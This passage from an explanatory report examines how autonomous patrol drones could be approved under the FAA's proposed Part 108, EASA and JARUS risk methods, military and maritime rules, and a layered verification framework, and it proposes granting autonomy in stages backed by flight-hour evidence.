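The proposal replaces the pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither needs an FAA pilot certificate. In a passage quoted in DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025), the agency wrote that the pilot's role would continue to decrease as drones became more autonomous. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), some operators objected that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems, which would effectively rule out flying by hand. They also complained that the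 proposal would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107 without a clear way for waiver holders to move to the new rules.

That objection has some force for an aircraft with weak automation, since a person who can take the controls is a useful backup. It has less force for the patrol aircraft, because the two-second link delay makes flying by hand a poor remedy.

Manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards agreed by industry, and the FAA would accept airworthiness on that basis instead of certifying each aircraft in the traditional way. This is quicker and cheaper, but it depends heavily on what the standards require. If they set no limit on requests to the operator, an accepted aircraft could still send far too many.

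The approval an operator needs would depend on risk. Small, lower-risk operations would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, a training programme and a safety management system. The FAA would assess flights with several drones case by case, so a company that wanted one coordinator for five patrol aircraft would have good reason to submit results from a workload trial.

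The right-of-way proposal was the most disputed part. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the comment period in January, explains that Part 108 drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft. They would have to give way in four cases:

- The crewed aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative.
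- The flight is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The flight is over the most densely populated category of area.

Drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over those densely populated areas. Over open water, a glider pilot without a transmitter would have to give way to the patrol aircraft, which would not need to detect the glider. If the pilot first notices the patrol aircraft at one kilometre and the two close at 120 metres per second, the pilot has about eight seconds to avoid a collision, less than the 12.5 seconds the patrol aircraft takes for its own response.

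More than half of about 3,100 comments discussed right of way. Many commenters raised practical problems with making crewed aircraft yield, and others thought the detection equipment too expensive and unproven. Many favoured wider use of position broadcasts, while a smaller group wanted drone operators to bear more of the cost. In January the FAA asked which cheaper broadcasting devices exist and whether they can warn a pilot when they stop working. A reliable device would solve much of the problem, but only for pilots who carry it.

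Part 108 approval therefore doesn't prove that the patrol aircraft can detect every aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. A buyer who wants that ability would still need the staged encounters.

The proposal would still produce useful service records. Operators would report each drone's flight hours, losses of control or communication, unplanned landings, and malfunctions that took it into an unauthorised area. An engineer could divide the failures by the hours to get a failure rate. The fact sheet's lists don't include how often a coordinator had to intervene, so a buyer interested in operator attention would have to collect that figure separately.

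### Approval in Europe, in armed forces and at sea

JARUS, whose automation levels appeared among the definitions, has a separate method for approving drone operations called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. An applicant scores the danger to people on the ground, based mainly on the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below. The applicant also scores the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. Together the scores put the operation on one of six levels. Higher levels require more safeguards and stronger evidence, ranging from the applicant's own declaration to checks by an independent party. At the fourth level, the target is less than one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours, the same rate as in the crash example.

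EU authorities use this method for operations that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need full certification. EASA verifies the aircraft's design at the fourth level and certifies it at the top two. Requirements are strictest where a crash would do the most harm, so an aircraft patrolling empty water would face lighter requirements than the same aircraft over a city. But the method mainly concerns injuries, and an aircraft could fail to report a boat in distress without losing control or hitting anyone.

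EASA treats AI separately, and in November 2025 it proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. These cover AI that assists people or works with them. Requirements for systems that decide and act with little human supervision were to come later. In its earlier guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and test the model on data it has not seen. This approach would fit well for a patrol aircraft that used AI to fill in a boat's identity for the operator to confirm. It would be harder to apply if the aircraft used AI to replan its route for most of an hour without supervision.

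The UK's Military Aviation Authority also sorts unmanned aircraft by risk, and treats those in its highest category much like crewed aircraft. The main difference from the civil methods is that a named senior person, the duty holder, is personally accountable for the risk to life. The duty holder needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The claims in the table could form part of that safety case. A duty holder could also refuse to let one operator run five aircraft, even if all five were airworthy.

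A Pentagon manual from December 2024 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to evaluate the system together with the people who will use it, and to keep evaluating it as the software and operating conditions change. Permission to fly comes separately from each service's airworthiness authority, and armed systems must also meet the weapons directive's test rules. The manual meets the buyer's needs most closely on operator attention, because an aircraft that overwhelmed its crew could fail the test even if nothing broke, but the test team still has to choose the pass marks.

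At sea, the MASS Code sets goals and leaves designers to show how a ship meets them. According to IMO, an autonomous ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be and must comply with the existing convention on safety at sea. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) also describes the code as goal-based. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, because the code doesn't have to name a particular sensor. But until flag states agree on numerical criteria, two of them could accept different evidence for the same goal.

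IMO planned to restart its working group in December 2026 to prepare a trial period, start writing the binding version of the rules in 2028, and adopt it by July 2030. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) dates the first reviews of the rules to 2018. If the binding rules take effect in 2032 as planned, they will have taken about 14 years, during which the software on board will have changed many times.

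### The layered framework of 2020

Fisher and colleagues looked for a method that would work across all these fields. They divided an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers, each of which needs different evidence.

The reactions layer handles quick, low-level control, as an autopilot does. On the patrol aircraft, it keeps the wings level and flies the commanded turn. Engineers can assess it with simulation and ordinary flight tests.

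The rules layer applies written rules, such as the rules of the air or the limits of the search area. If the software represents these rules explicitly, engineers can prove that it follows them and examine why it made a decision. For example, a car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit in memory or because speeding seems the best way to avoid an accident, and the two cases need different remedies.

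The principles layer covers situations where the rules don't fit or following them would do harm. In one example, an unmanned aircraft about to crash can either enter a closed but unpopulated area or fall on a town. It should tell air traffic control and enter the closed area. The patrol aircraft would face the same choice if its engine failed between the firing range and a crowded beach. Its rule never to enter the range would then be wrong, unless the planners had written an exception.

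Fisher and colleagues work out what to test by looking at how authorities license people. A pilot has to show physical skill, knowledge of the work, knowledge of the regulations and a sense of which rules matter most. Each has a counterpart for software, but it may have to be tested differently. A written exam works for people because they can't memorise every answer, whereas software could store the whole rulebook without being able to apply it. Examiners also assume that a pilot has common sense and wants to survive, so for software, someone has to write down what those qualities normally prevent and test for it.

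This is a good way to find missing requirements, but a poor guide to how much testing is enough. An examiner can watch a pilot make a few landings and reasonably expect the next one to be similar, because people who can land in a light crosswind can usually cope with a slightly stronger one. Software may fail in the stronger wind without warning. The principles layer is the hardest to certify, because nobody can list every situation in which a rule should be overridden. The buyer can make this layer smaller by having the aircraft ask a person when there is time.

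Later work has made more progress on the methods than on certification. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), from a technical committee of industry, academic and government experts, covers verification, which checks a system against its specification, but deliberately leaves out certification. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues, whose workshop included Fisher, still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. They add that some useful techniques are well known in universities but have not become normal practice in industry.

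### Learned components and software updates

Fisher and colleagues point out that approval usually rests on three assumptions: the hazards are finite, engineers can identify them all beforehand, and the list won't change during the system's life. Learned software makes all three harder to defend. If the patrol aircraft's detector learned from images of boats, nobody can list every combination of light, waves and hull shape that would confuse it. If it kept learning in flight, it could behave differently on the hundredth patrol than it did in testing.

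Freezing the model before approval solves the second problem. The aircraft can still collect images, but engineers use them to train a new version ashore and test it before any aircraft flies with it. But the fleet keeps making a known mistake until the new version is ready.

Software updates add another problem. If the supplier changes the software every three months, five aircraft would fly about 3,640 hours on each version. If none crashed, those hours would support a claim of less than one crash per 1,215 hours. The fleet would never reach 30,000 hours on a single version. If every update cancelled all earlier evidence, the supplier could not keep improving the aircraft and also prove that it was safe.

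If an update changes only the separate planner, and its messages to the other parts stay the same, the proof about the mission manager and the tests of the monitor still hold. The supplier repeats only the tests that the planner affects. An update to the detector requires new encounters and identification scenarios, because better recognition of fishing boats may come with worse recognition of gliders. The supplier should also rerun the old scenarios to check whether the update has broken something that used to work.

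*ARC* (2026), a proposal for approving robots that use AI, would require an evaluation of the exact model version that an operator intends to deploy, in scenarios chosen for that robot and its surroundings. The whole robot would then need an independent assessment before approval, because tests of a model alone don't capture sensor errors, imprecise movements or what happens over a shift of several hours. That assessment would expire after a time. Its standard, CRAB, is still a draft, but the principle is sound. A buyer can apply the principle now by recording the software version with every test result and stating which changes require which tests to be repeated.

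### Granting autonomy in stages

No buyer can gather 30,000 hours of evidence before the first patrol, so some of it has to come from use. The safest way to do this is to begin where a failure would do little harm and extend the aircraft's permissions as the evidence grows. The stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the aircraft may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol open water by day, with one operator per aircraft who approves every detour | 3,000 hours without a crash, plus the encounter and asking tests |
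| 2 | Make detours of up to 2 km by itself, with five aircraft per operator | The workload trial before it begins, then 30,000 hours in total without a crash |
| 3 | Patrol near harbours and at night | New encounter, asking and workload tests in those conditions before it begins |

Five aircraft would finish the first stage in 75 days. By then the buyer could be 95 percent confident that the aircraft would crash less than once per 1,000 hours, a rate that might be acceptable over empty water but not over a beach.

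Supervision during the early stages can hide failures. If an operator stops an aircraft from entering the firing range, the log shows no breach, although the aircraft might have entered it if the operator had been watching four other aircraft as well. Testers should therefore count such an intervention as a failure. Replaying the flight in simulation without the operator's command can help them judge what would have happened.

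Testing in stages also tends to produce evidence about common situations. The five aircraft could complete the first two stages without meeting a glider or all requesting help at the same moment, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Testers have to create these events deliberately, because waiting for them would take too long and the first real one might be an accident.

Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. A company that has bought aircraft for harbour work loses money every day they remain over open water, and it may start to treat time spent at a stage as enough for promotion. The approval should therefore name the person who decides each promotion and list the events that send the aircraft back a stage, such as a crash, an unauthorised entry into the firing range, or a month in which more than 13 percent of requests expire.
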